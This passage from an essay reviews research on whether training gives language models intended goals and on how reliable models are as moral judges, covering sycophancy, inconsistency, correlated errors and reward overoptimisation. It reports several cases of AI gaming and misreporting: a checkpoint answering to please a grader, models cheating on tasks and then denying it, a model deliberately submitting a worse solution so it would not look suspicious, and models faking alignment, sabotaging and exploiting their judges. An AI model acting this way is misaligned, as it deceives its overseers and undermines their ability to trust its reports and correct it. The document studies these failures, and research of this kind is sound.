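Doing what developers intend also works in many environments, so variety alone doesn't favour seeking reward over doing what they intend. Reward-seeking gains its advantage on tasks that the grader marks wrongly. If the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend in 1 per cent of 10,000 rounds, the reward-seeking strategy gains 100 rounds on the honest one, which is again a factor of about 14,000. Real training is messier, but the example shows how training with a fairly accurate grader could still lead a model to attend to the grader.

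Training can penalise bad choices, but only when the score registers them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, placed models in four environments that allowed shortcuts. Models learned to appear safe only when a situation looked like a test, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that an automatic measure scored highly, and to alter a score that had been left exposed. In some cases their ordinary performance scores stayed the same or rose while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through later training or became harder to remove.

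Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple goals that would lead a model to score about as well as possible in training, and says there is no strong reason to single it out from the others. The paper also says it is far from certain that any of these goals will arise, because developers can sometimes arrange training so that a model with the intended goals scores nearly as well.

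### When a model knows that an act is unintended

In one test of a late o3 checkpoint, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The checkpoint plainly understood the request. It noted the mismatch in its written reasoning, concluded that it should output an even number, and answered 4. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, but there were others. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts from two o3 checkpoints, and final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

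Other models have acted in ways they could recognise as unwanted. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that recent models sometimes cheated on its tasks, yet disavowed cheating when asked. In 2026 Anthropic described an incident in which one of its Claude Mythos models obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model would have had no reason to hide what it had done unless it represented the developers' likely objection.

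These cases are some evidence against the claim that a language model's predictions and actions are hard to separate. The o3 checkpoint understood the request and produced its answer with the same network, even in the same passage of reasoning, but the answer fit the grader rather than the request. The cases do not show that this separation is common, since models usually give an odd number when asked for one.

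Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, suggests a different way for words and actions to diverge. He draws an analogy to Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, Germany's ambassador to Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg passed on reassurances about German troop movements and probably believed them. He learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Soviet officials could have correctly judged him sincere and still been mistaken about what Germany was going to do.

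Yudkowsky concluded from using two leading models in August 2026 that the part that talks to users, and apologises to them, did not seem to control the part that writes code. If so, a model could answer sincerely and correctly when asked whether an act was wrong, and the answer would not affect the act. This is one person's impression, and the odd-number case doesn't fit it well, because there the written reasoning led directly to the choice. But developers would need different remedies for the two problems. Better monitoring of a model's reasoning might catch the checkpoint that decided to ignore the user, but it would not catch the problem if the part that talks to users didn't know what the other part planned to do.

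A model can also reason about a grader without writing that reasoning down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

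### Training on good principles

Developers can instruct a model in its prompt, adjust its internal activity while it runs, or train it. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks these methods in increasing order of both effort and effect, and notes that prompts can achieve a surprising amount but have an unstable influence. Training is therefore the fairest test of whether a stated value can become a goal.

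In 2025 Bronson Schoen and others at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to reason about written principles against deceiving people and acting covertly, then tested it in 26 kinds of situation outside the training data. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, a smaller model. These reductions are large, and they are what someone who defends training on good choices would have predicted.

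However, the trained models wrote more often that they might be being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that the awareness explained part of the improvement. Højmark and colleagues add that the training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. A reward-seeking model might learn that graders dislike covert action and avoid it only where it expects a grader.

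In 2026 Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train for good character more broadly. They wrote realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and openness to correction, in fields including health, science and education. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than one trained for the same amount without it on more than 80 per cent of over 50 benchmarks, including tests of reward hacking, deception and harmful advice.

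OpenAI reports that the benefits extended to tasks and grading methods not used in training, and that they appeared even when the training situations came from a single field. The models were also harder to steer towards harm. This last result is particularly useful because it shows that the traits persisted under pressure to abandon them, but the models might still have resisted users because of their beliefs about how they would be graded.

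*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), an independent attempt to repeat the work, had mixed results. Samyani and Jozdien trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, for 100 steps. In each step the model wrote 16 scored replies to each of 32 prompts, or about 51,000 replies over the whole run. It improved in fields outside its training and on alignment benchmarks, and held up better when prompts told it to adopt a harmful character. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their artificial training examples were not good enough for these models, or that the models had less room to improve.

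Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems search for training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is good evidence that training can penalise bad behaviour once somebody can measure it. It is weaker evidence about goals that lead to good behaviour on every available benchmark, the kind Bensinger had in mind.

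A technique called inoculation prompting bears more directly on his argument. When Anthropic researchers taught a model about reward hacking and trained it on coding tasks where it could cheat, the model also began to pretend to be aligned and to attempt sabotage. Conventional safety training on chat-like prompts improved its behaviour in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. When the training prompts said that exploiting the scoring was allowed, the model cheated as before and received the same rewards, but it learned something different from them, and the bad behaviour spread much less.

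Rewards therefore don't fully determine which of several possible goals a model learns, and developers can influence which one it learns by changing what a rewarded act means in its context. This helps Bensinger's critics, because developers can partly fill the gap he identified. But Højmark and colleagues describe the technique as only a partial remedy, and the model can still carry unwanted behaviour into new situations.

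A researcher could usefully combine the two kinds of experiment by taking a model trained for honesty and openness to correction and giving its copies documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree. If the copies kept their promise about 90 per cent of the time, whichever party they believed was rewarding honesty, that would be much better evidence that the model was pursuing honesty than another high score on an honesty benchmark. A gap of 78 points between the two cases would suggest that training had mainly taught the model what graders like.

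Even a model that passed might not keep its character through later training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* warns that the assistant's character can drift during reinforcement learning, because this stage can now use at least as much computing power as the original training on text, and its tasks look very different from that text. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* expects more continuity, and argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. That would be encouraging if today's models had learned to care about people, but a habit of pleasing graders could carry over too.

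## How accurate and consistent models' value judgements are

Developers can use a language model as a judge without first settling what its goals are. If it only scores another system's plans, they mainly need to know whether the scores are right. A reliable judge meets three conditions on ordinary questions, such as whether a man may sell his late mother's piano without asking his sister. Its verdicts agree with a standard named in advance, stay the same when only the wording changes, and reflect what the model concluded rather than what the asker wants to hear.

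A judge can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, one that always blamed the older person in a family quarrel would give the same verdict no matter who asked or how they told the story, but the verdict would often be wrong.

### Whose answers count as correct

Barnett's standard for GPT-4 was the judgement of an ordinary person. A company might prefer the judgement of a panel of experts, or the values people would hold after long reflection. The same model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, a model that calls it acceptable to eat mammals regularly agrees with most professors outside philosophy but disagrees with most ethics professors.

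Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and most ordinary people differ from most of an expert panel on 20 of them. Suppose also that reflection would reverse 15 of the ordinary majority's answers, including 12 on which the experts already disagree with it. Two imaginary models would then get these scores:

| Model | Against the average person | Against the expert panel | Against idealised values |
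|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the average person | 100 | 80 | 85 |
| Copies the expert panel | 80 | 100 | 89 |

We couldn't fill in the last column for a real model, because we don't know the correct answers. A model's score in one of the other two columns only loosely limits its score in the other. If a model matched ordinary people on 90 of the questions, it could match the experts on anywhere from 70 to 90.

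"The average person" is a vague standard unless the population is specified. Early evidence came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) gave its dilemmas to language models and found that their choices differed from human preferences, sometimes strongly, and that one model's choices varied with the language of the question. If a model used as a judge agrees with Americans in English, a developer therefore cannot assume that it will agree with Americans, or with any other group, in Japanese.

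A model can also agree with people about which option is better but disagree about how much better it is. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024, and they mostly had the same preferences as people, but stronger ones. People's preference for saving the larger group scored 0.6 on a measure of how strongly a feature affects the choice, while GPT-4's scored more than 0.9. These models are old, but developers of new models still have to decide whether to match the majority's choice or the strength of people's preferences.

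MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from a single ethicist's verdicts and tried to predict her verdicts on new cases. A perfect score would have shown that the program agreed with her. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, and that medical ethicists disagree about both cases and principles. An expert panel therefore needs a rule for combining its members' opinions.

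### How models compare with people and experts

Models have matched common sense on easy questions for some years. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) describes a survey from May 2023 in which 28 models chose between two actions in about 1,400 dilemmas. Most chose the obviously better action when there was one, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The exceptions were mostly about sport. For example, 11 of the 28 models chose to fake a foul in a basketball game.

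Dynomight, who also estimated the information in DNA, asked a harder kind of question by giving twelve moral puzzles to 1,547 readers of the blog and eight leading models. In one, Alice could painlessly kill her rich, terminally ill grandmother before medical bills used up the inheritance, and spend the money on saving a child's life. Readers and models estimated what percentage of Western adults would agree that she should. Readers also gave their own opinions.

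The models' predictions were fairly close to the readers' average prediction, though the answers were more scattered for the stranger puzzles and Gemini refused to answer half the questions. The match is decent evidence that models can predict roughly what educated people expect others to say. It's weaker evidence of accuracy, because nobody surveyed Western adults in general, so both sets of predictions could be wrong in the same way. The readers' own views would have been a poor substitute for such a survey. About 12 per cent of them thought Alice should kill her grandmother, and all but 11 per cent supported requiring egg producers to use a technique that spares male chicks from slaughter.

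*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, using 20 dilemmas that readers had sent to his *New York Times* column, "The Ethicist". The researchers gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a guide to style, and it then wrote its own advice. Of 187 participants, some rated the usefulness of individual pieces of advice and others chose between Appiah's and GPT-4's, all without knowing who had written what. The ratings did not differ significantly, and the participants who chose between the two preferred GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time.

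In 2023, Meincke and colleagues collected data from participants who included a small panel of clergy and academics specialising in ethics. The panel chose GPT-4's advice 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 members made these choices, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Meincke and colleagues also cite a later study by Danica Dillion and others, in which people rated GPT-4o's advice above advice from a representative sample of people and above Appiah's.

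The ratings don't show that these models were as good at ethics as Appiah. Participants rated how useful the advice seemed, and two advisers who recommended opposite things could have received the same ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to a similar experiment with undergraduates' answers, argues that readers were responding to style. Labels also affect which advice people prefer. In a larger experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 46 per cent of participants preferred the human's advice when they didn't know its source, and 53 per cent when they did.

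*MoReBench* (2025) tests models' reasoning instead. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 per dilemma. Each criterion describes one thing that good reasoning about the dilemma should include or avoid, and has a weight between −3 and +3. Another language model checks which criteria a model's written reasoning satisfies.

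The 14 models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, satisfied an average of 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations against one another. GPT-5 satisfied 51.5 per cent of the weighing criteria, Claude Opus 4.1 43.3 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 26.9 per cent. In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer left out the risk that pupils who relied on a tutor might stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament.

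These scores don't show that models reason worse than philosophers. Experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning about 30 of the dilemmas, in about 500 words each, and it scored 0.53 on the benchmark's overall scale, where 1 is perfect. Longer reasoning also satisfies more criteria, which may be why a small Qwen model beat Claude Opus 4.1 by 21 points on weighing considerations.

A high score also doesn't mean that a model reached the right verdict. Other experts argued for the opposite conclusions in the same 30 dilemmas and scored 0.55. The designers intended this, having chosen dilemmas with more than one defensible answer. The choice of experts would matter too. On a further set of 150 dilemmas, models scored about 66 per cent when they had to reason like Kant and 65 per cent like Bentham, but 58 per cent like Aristotle, so a panel of Aristotelians would probably have rated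 the same models lower.

### The same question in other words

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* found that ChatGPT in 2023 argued either for or against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the question was worded. Changes in wording are less likely to sway newer models, but they still sometimes do.

The largest recent test, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), used 2,939 posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the original conflict. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged who was at fault, with the options being the narrator, the other party, both, neither, or impossible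 to say. The study also varied the models' instructions on 100 of the original posts.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three repeated runs did not all match) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A hint about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions appeared in a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
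| The prompt did not ask for a verdict | 55.0% |

Changing trivial details affected the models' verdicts no more than asking the same question again. Changing the point of view, for instance by retelling the quarrel in the third person, had a large effect. Some of this may be reasonable, because a sensible reader trusts a neutral account more than one from somebody involved in the quarrel. It's harder to defend a verdict that changes when the same instructions are moved to a different place.

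Inconsistency also limits accuracy. If two versions of a dilemma get different verdicts, at least one must be wrong by any standard that gives both versions the same single answer. Therefore

average error rate ≥ (share of verdicts that change) / 2

If 24.3 per cent of verdicts change between the two versions, the average error rate across them is at least 12 per cent, whether the standard is the average person, a panel of ethicists or idealised values. This calculation is unusually useful in ethics because it doesn't require an answer key. The actual error rate could be higher, because a model can give the same wrong verdict on both versions.

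*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) varies the wording of dilemmas to test models for omission bias, a preference for doing nothing whatever the result. One dilemma involves a driver who has hit a deer, leaving it badly injured and suffering. In one version, a friend will kill the deer humanely if asked to, and the model must say whether to ask. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the model must say whether to stop him. The consistent answers are yes and then no if the deer should be killed to end its suffering, and no and then yes if it should be left alive. Answering no both times would suggest omission bias, because the deer would be left to suffer in one version and killed in the other.

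Across 218 such pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered no to both versions 17.9 per cent of the time and yes to both 0.5 per cent of the time. GLM-4.6 answered no to both 25.2 per cent of the time. Grok 4.3 had no clear bias towards inaction. It answered no to both 11.9 per cent of the time and yes to both 14.7 per cent of the time, so it was still inconsistent on more than a quarter of the pairs. These rates are higher than they would be for typical dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only cases on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. On a random sample from the larger original pool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered no to both only 8.3 per cent of the time.

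The method comes from Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder's *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), which tested four models from that year. It reported that the models favoured inaction more strongly than a representative sample of 285 Americans did, and that most of the models also tended to answer no regardless of the question. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, reversing a question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7.

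Training on human judgements may have caused this. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, an account of the study, that a version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot had both biases, while one trained only to predict text had neither. People who compare replies to one question at a time may prefer a cautious "no" each time without noticing that these answers contradict each other. If so, a model trained on their comparisons would be less consistent than they are, even if each comparison was sincere.

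Letting a model reason before it answers makes its answers somewhat more consistent. In Lee and colleagues' test of eight mostly small models, reasoning cut double noes from 30 to 14 per cent but raised double yeses from 6 to 14 per cent, so the share of consistent pairs rose only from 64 to 72 per cent. Telling the models to argue against their first answer made them less consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and found that they still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the researchers rearranged the instructions.

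A judge that scores plans should also be able to rank wrongs by how bad they are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. There were seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which make 21 pairs. For its answers to fit a ranking, a model that judges physical harm worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disloyalty must also judge physical harm worse than disloyalty.

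Each model answered 12 sets of these questions, covering six levels of severity with the two options in both orders. The answers fit a consistent ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, whereas random answers would do so in about one set in 416. But when Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders at the same severity, the results differed in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, gave matching results at only three of the six levels.

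Averaging over all 12 sets hid most of this. Four of the five models then ranked the harms almost identically, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people do. Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to cancel a preference for whichever option comes first, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match any ranking from the individual sets. It would therefore be a poor guide to how the model would judge a particular plan.

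The models in this test answered without reasoning first, so they may do better in normal use. The order of the cases also affects philosophers' verdicts, so a panel of ethicists might also fail a test like this. The problem is easier to correct in a model, because a developer can ask every question in both orders and discard the verdicts that change.

### Siding with whoever asks

Moral sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear about who is in the right. Researchers test for it by presenting the same dispute from both sides. For example, two sisters who have quarrelled over their mother's piano might each ask a chatbot which of them is right. If both accounts contain the same facts and only one sister can be right, a chatbot that agrees with both must be wrong once.

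In an earlier study by Cheng and others, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite, models supported both sides in nearly half of the forum's disputes. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a similar rate, 45.3 per cent, for a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family.

The three Google DeepMind researchers then tried to improve the model's moral judgement by training it to argue well. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and paired each with five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism. For every pairing, the model wrote eight arguments, compared them two at a time, and received a higher reward for those it preferred. On difficult dilemmas from another collection, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3 per cent of its verdicts before the training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. But it still supported both sides in 44.0 per cent of disputes,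 and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. A developer who had tested only whether the order of the options mattered would have thought that the model's judgement had improved.

Adding four carefully chosen examples to the prompt reduced sycophancy more than the training did, to 26.8 per cent. But the model then accepted the user's framing of a problem in 29 per cent of posts, up from 5 per cent, and called 32 of 587 easy dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5. This suggests that sycophancy has no single cause that a developer can remove. The result comes from one small model, though, and larger ones may respond differently.

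Models sometimes judge a narrator more harshly when the narrator claims to be innocent. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to posts, the share of verdicts that put the narrator at fault rose by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend for drinking tea when caffeine made her anxious. With a claim of innocence added, three of the four models changed their verdict from nobody's fault to his.

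The task a model is given may matter more than such remarks. When the prompt required a verdict, the models put the narrator alone at fault 38.2 per cent of the time. When they received only the story, the figure fell to 9.2 per cent, and 21 per cent of the replies gave no verdict at all. The replies alone can't show whether the models reached an unfavourable verdict and politely withheld it, or reached no verdict until the prompt required one.

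A developer who uses a model as a judge will demand a verdict, so the higher figure is more relevant. But a test that demands verdicts would make the model look more frank than it is with someone seeking advice about a quarrel. A model may also try to please someone besides the asker. If it has learned to satisfy graders, as the later o3 checkpoints had, it might firmly contradict a user because it expects a grader to approve.

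### A thousand copies of one judge

A developer can reduce random errors by asking many judges and averaging their scores, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges each score a plan, their errors are equally large on average, and any two judges' errors have correlation r. If r is 0, they err independently, and if r is 1, they always make the same error. If σ² is the variance of one judge's error, then

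variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

With m independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

If r is 0.3, ten copies of a model are worth 2.7 independent judges. A thousand copies would cost the developer a hundred times as much and be worth only 3.3. That is almost the limit, because no number of copies can be worth more than 1/r.

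An r of 0.3 may be too low for copies of one model. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96.1 per cent of the forum posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, so another copy would usually have repeated its mistakes. If r were 0.9, a thousand copies would provide only as much information as 1.1 independent judges.

People with different jobs, religions and upbringings probably share fewer errors. If r were 0.02 for such a panel, 30 people would be worth 19 independent judges, nearly six times as many as the thousand copies with an r of 0.3. The formula measures how much averaging helps but not how accurate each judge is, so a panel of careless people could still be less accurate than the copies. In this example, the copies' average would be more accurate only if a typical person's errors were more than about 2.4 times as large as the model's.

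The 0.02 figure is only an illustration. It would be far too low for a question on which nearly everyone makes the same mistake, as Englishmen did about the slave trade in 1752.

Models from different companies might also share fewer errors than copies of one model do. The four models in the forum study agreed with one another on 63 to 77 per cent of the posts, depending on the pair. We can't infer from this how many errors they shared, because judges also agree when both are right. Two judges who are each right about 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on 68 per cent of them if their errors are independent, and on about 78 per cent if the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Two judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on 82 per cent even if their errors are independent. A developer needs to know the right answers, at least for a sample of questions,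 to distinguish shared knowledge from shared mistakes.

### Checks an outsider could run

An outsider who can send questions to a model could test all of this without seeing its weights or training data. To check agreement, she should first choose a standard, such as the majority view of adults in Kenya, and then survey those adults on questions the model is unlikely to have seen. If she asks 400 questions and the model matches the majority on 80 per cent of them, her estimate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. She should also record how often one adult, picked at random, matches the majority. If the typical adult does so 85 per cent of the time and the model 75, the model fails Barnett's standard. To use an expert panel's view as the standard, she would need to survey the experts separately. She cannot run this check for idealised values.

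She can check the effect of wording without a survey, by putting each version of the 218 pairs from Lee and colleagues, or of pairs she writes herself, to the model several times. If its verdicts change in 5 per cent of cases when she repeats a question and in 20 per cent when she rewords it, the model has failed the check. She should report each order and wording separately, because an average can look stable when the individual answers are not. If the model answers no to both versions of a pair far more often than it answers yes to both, that is a sign of a bias towards inaction. Roughly equal numbers are more likely to come from general inconsistency.

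To test for sycophancy, she could write up a quarrel from both sides, with the same facts in each account, and ask the model who is in the right. An inconsistent model will sometimes support both narrators by chance, but it should blame both about as often. If it supports both in 45 per cent of quarrels and blames both in 3 per cent, it is favouring whoever asks. She should repeat the test without asking for a verdict, since people usually don't ask for one when they tell a chatbot about their troubles.

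To look for shared errors, a researcher could count the questions that two judges both get wrong. If each judge is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4 per cent of the questions. If both are wrong on 12 per cent, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and any number of such judges would be worth no more than two independent ones.

A model might pass a test of its value judgements because its developers trained it on the same questions. *MoReBench* keeps half of its 1,000 dilemmas private to make this less likely. Private questions can still look like a test, so an evaluator would learn more by hiding some of them in ordinary requests, such as a request to edit a letter or to work on a family budget that leaves out one of the children.

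## Whether a model's judgements hold up in new cases and under optimisation

A model could pass all these tests and still be a poor judge for a system that makes its own plans. The tests mostly measure how often the model is right about the kinds of case people think of. A system that plans searches many possible plans and acts on the one the model rates highest. That plan may be rated highest because it is very good or because the model greatly overrates it.

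Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for options that a given judge scores highly. Choosing the best of n options applies log₂ n bits of pressure, which is 1 bit for the better of two plans and about 20 bits for the best of a million.

### The best-rated of a thousand plans

Suppose a judge's rating of a plan is the plan's true value, V, plus an error, X. Across all plans, V and X are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A planner picks the highest-rated of 1,000 plans.

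The highest of 1,000 values from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average. Ratings vary more than true values do, because each rating is the sum of two varying quantities, and their standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The highest rating is therefore about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on average. A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the part of it that is real. When V and X both average zero,

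expected true value = rating × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of X)

Both variances are 1, so half of the rating is value and half is error. The winning plan's expected true value is about 2.3.

| Plans searched | Expected rating of the winner | Its expected true value | Expected true value with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

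As developers search through more options, the top-rated one keeps getting better, but its rating overstates its quality by a growing margin. If every judge's errors were like this, developers could search through as many options as they liked and discount the ratings.

### When one large error decides the winner

In a normal distribution, an error above 6 is more than a million times rarer than an error above 3. Errors in real life are often less well behaved. Suppose instead that an error twice as large is only four times rarer, so that

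probability that X exceeds x = 1 / x², for x of at least 1

This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. With normal errors, a plan with a very high rating is usually fairly good and has a fairly large error, whereas with heavy-tailed errors it is far more likely to be an ordinary plan with an enormous error. At high ratings under this distribution, a plan's expected true value is roughly 3 divided by its rating, so it falls as the rating rises.

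If the planner searches 1,000 plans, the top-rated plan will typically have a rating of about 38 and an expected true value of about 0.08. If it searches a million, the rating will be about 1,200 and the expected true value about 0.003. The average plan has a value of 0, so choosing at random would do almost as well.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in ratings are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher ratings eventually gives options no better than average. If the errors have a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the true value of the selected options keeps growing. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

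The usual penalty for moving away from the starting point during training is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is small when the trained model's outputs are nearly as likely under the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output that the judge vastly overrates. Its average rating can then rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

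Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. The scores of thousands of sampled texts looked mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring texts found none with an enormous score. This is encouraging, but the reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. For instance, an elaborate plan can do more good or harm than a simple one and is also harder to judge. One commenter thought this kind of dependence was more likely to cause trouble than heavy tails.

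### Whether average is safe

Another reader objected that a result no better than average is hardly a catastrophe, because it leaves people where they started. That is true of a chatbot whose replies are no better than before, but may not be true of a system that can make large changes to the world.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a humanoid robot to explain the difference. If the robot's controls are random, it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. If it is superintelligent and pursues a random goal, it will do everything it can to bring about some arrangement of the world unrelated to what people want. Most such arrangements would be terrible, because people have spent a long time making the present one suit them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) accordingly describes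 catastrophe as an AI agent undoing the benefits of past human activity.

Marklund and colleagues model a designer who has preferences over outcomes and sends an AI system a message about them. The system builds its objective from this message, so the objective can't contain more information about the preferences than the message does. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximises a fixed objective will cause a catastrophe unless the message is impractically long.

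The theorem applies only to a system that judges plans solely by their outcomes and chooses the very best one by its own objective. It does not apply to a system that imitates what people do or accepts the first plan that is good enough. The text used in training can be part of the message, so the bits do not have to come from answers to questions.

### Training against a judge

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the effect of optimisation pressure in 2022. Human answers were too expensive, so a large reward model took the place of people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. When the language model wrote n replies and the small judge chose the best, the large model's score followed

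score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the small judge. The score peaks at d = α / (2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results from up to 1,000 replies per request, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in true value, because with such errors the true value always rises with the rating. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the judge's training data. If longer answers are better in all the judge's training examples, the judge may keep giving longer answers higher ratings well past the point where extra length helps.

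A judge trained on more comparisons can withstand more pressure, but the improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true value is at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true value, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given request. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow at most 5.4σ. Doubling the 3.9σ limit would take about 8 trillion comparisons. So even if each human answer adds the same number of bits, later answers add much less improvement. The proof unrealistically treats the values of different replies as unrelated, but the predicted pattern closely matched experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

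A language model used as a judge might be harder to fool if it reasons before it scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with judges of up to 14 billion parameters. The judges learned from the verdicts of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also assessed the results. On ordinary replies, the largest judge that didn't reason scored 88 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect.

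Every language model trained against a judge of this kind nevertheless ended up exploiting it. Most got the highest possible score from their own judge, while their score from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Written marking guides raised the agreement to 90, but neither they nor a penalty on KL divergence prevented the exploitation.

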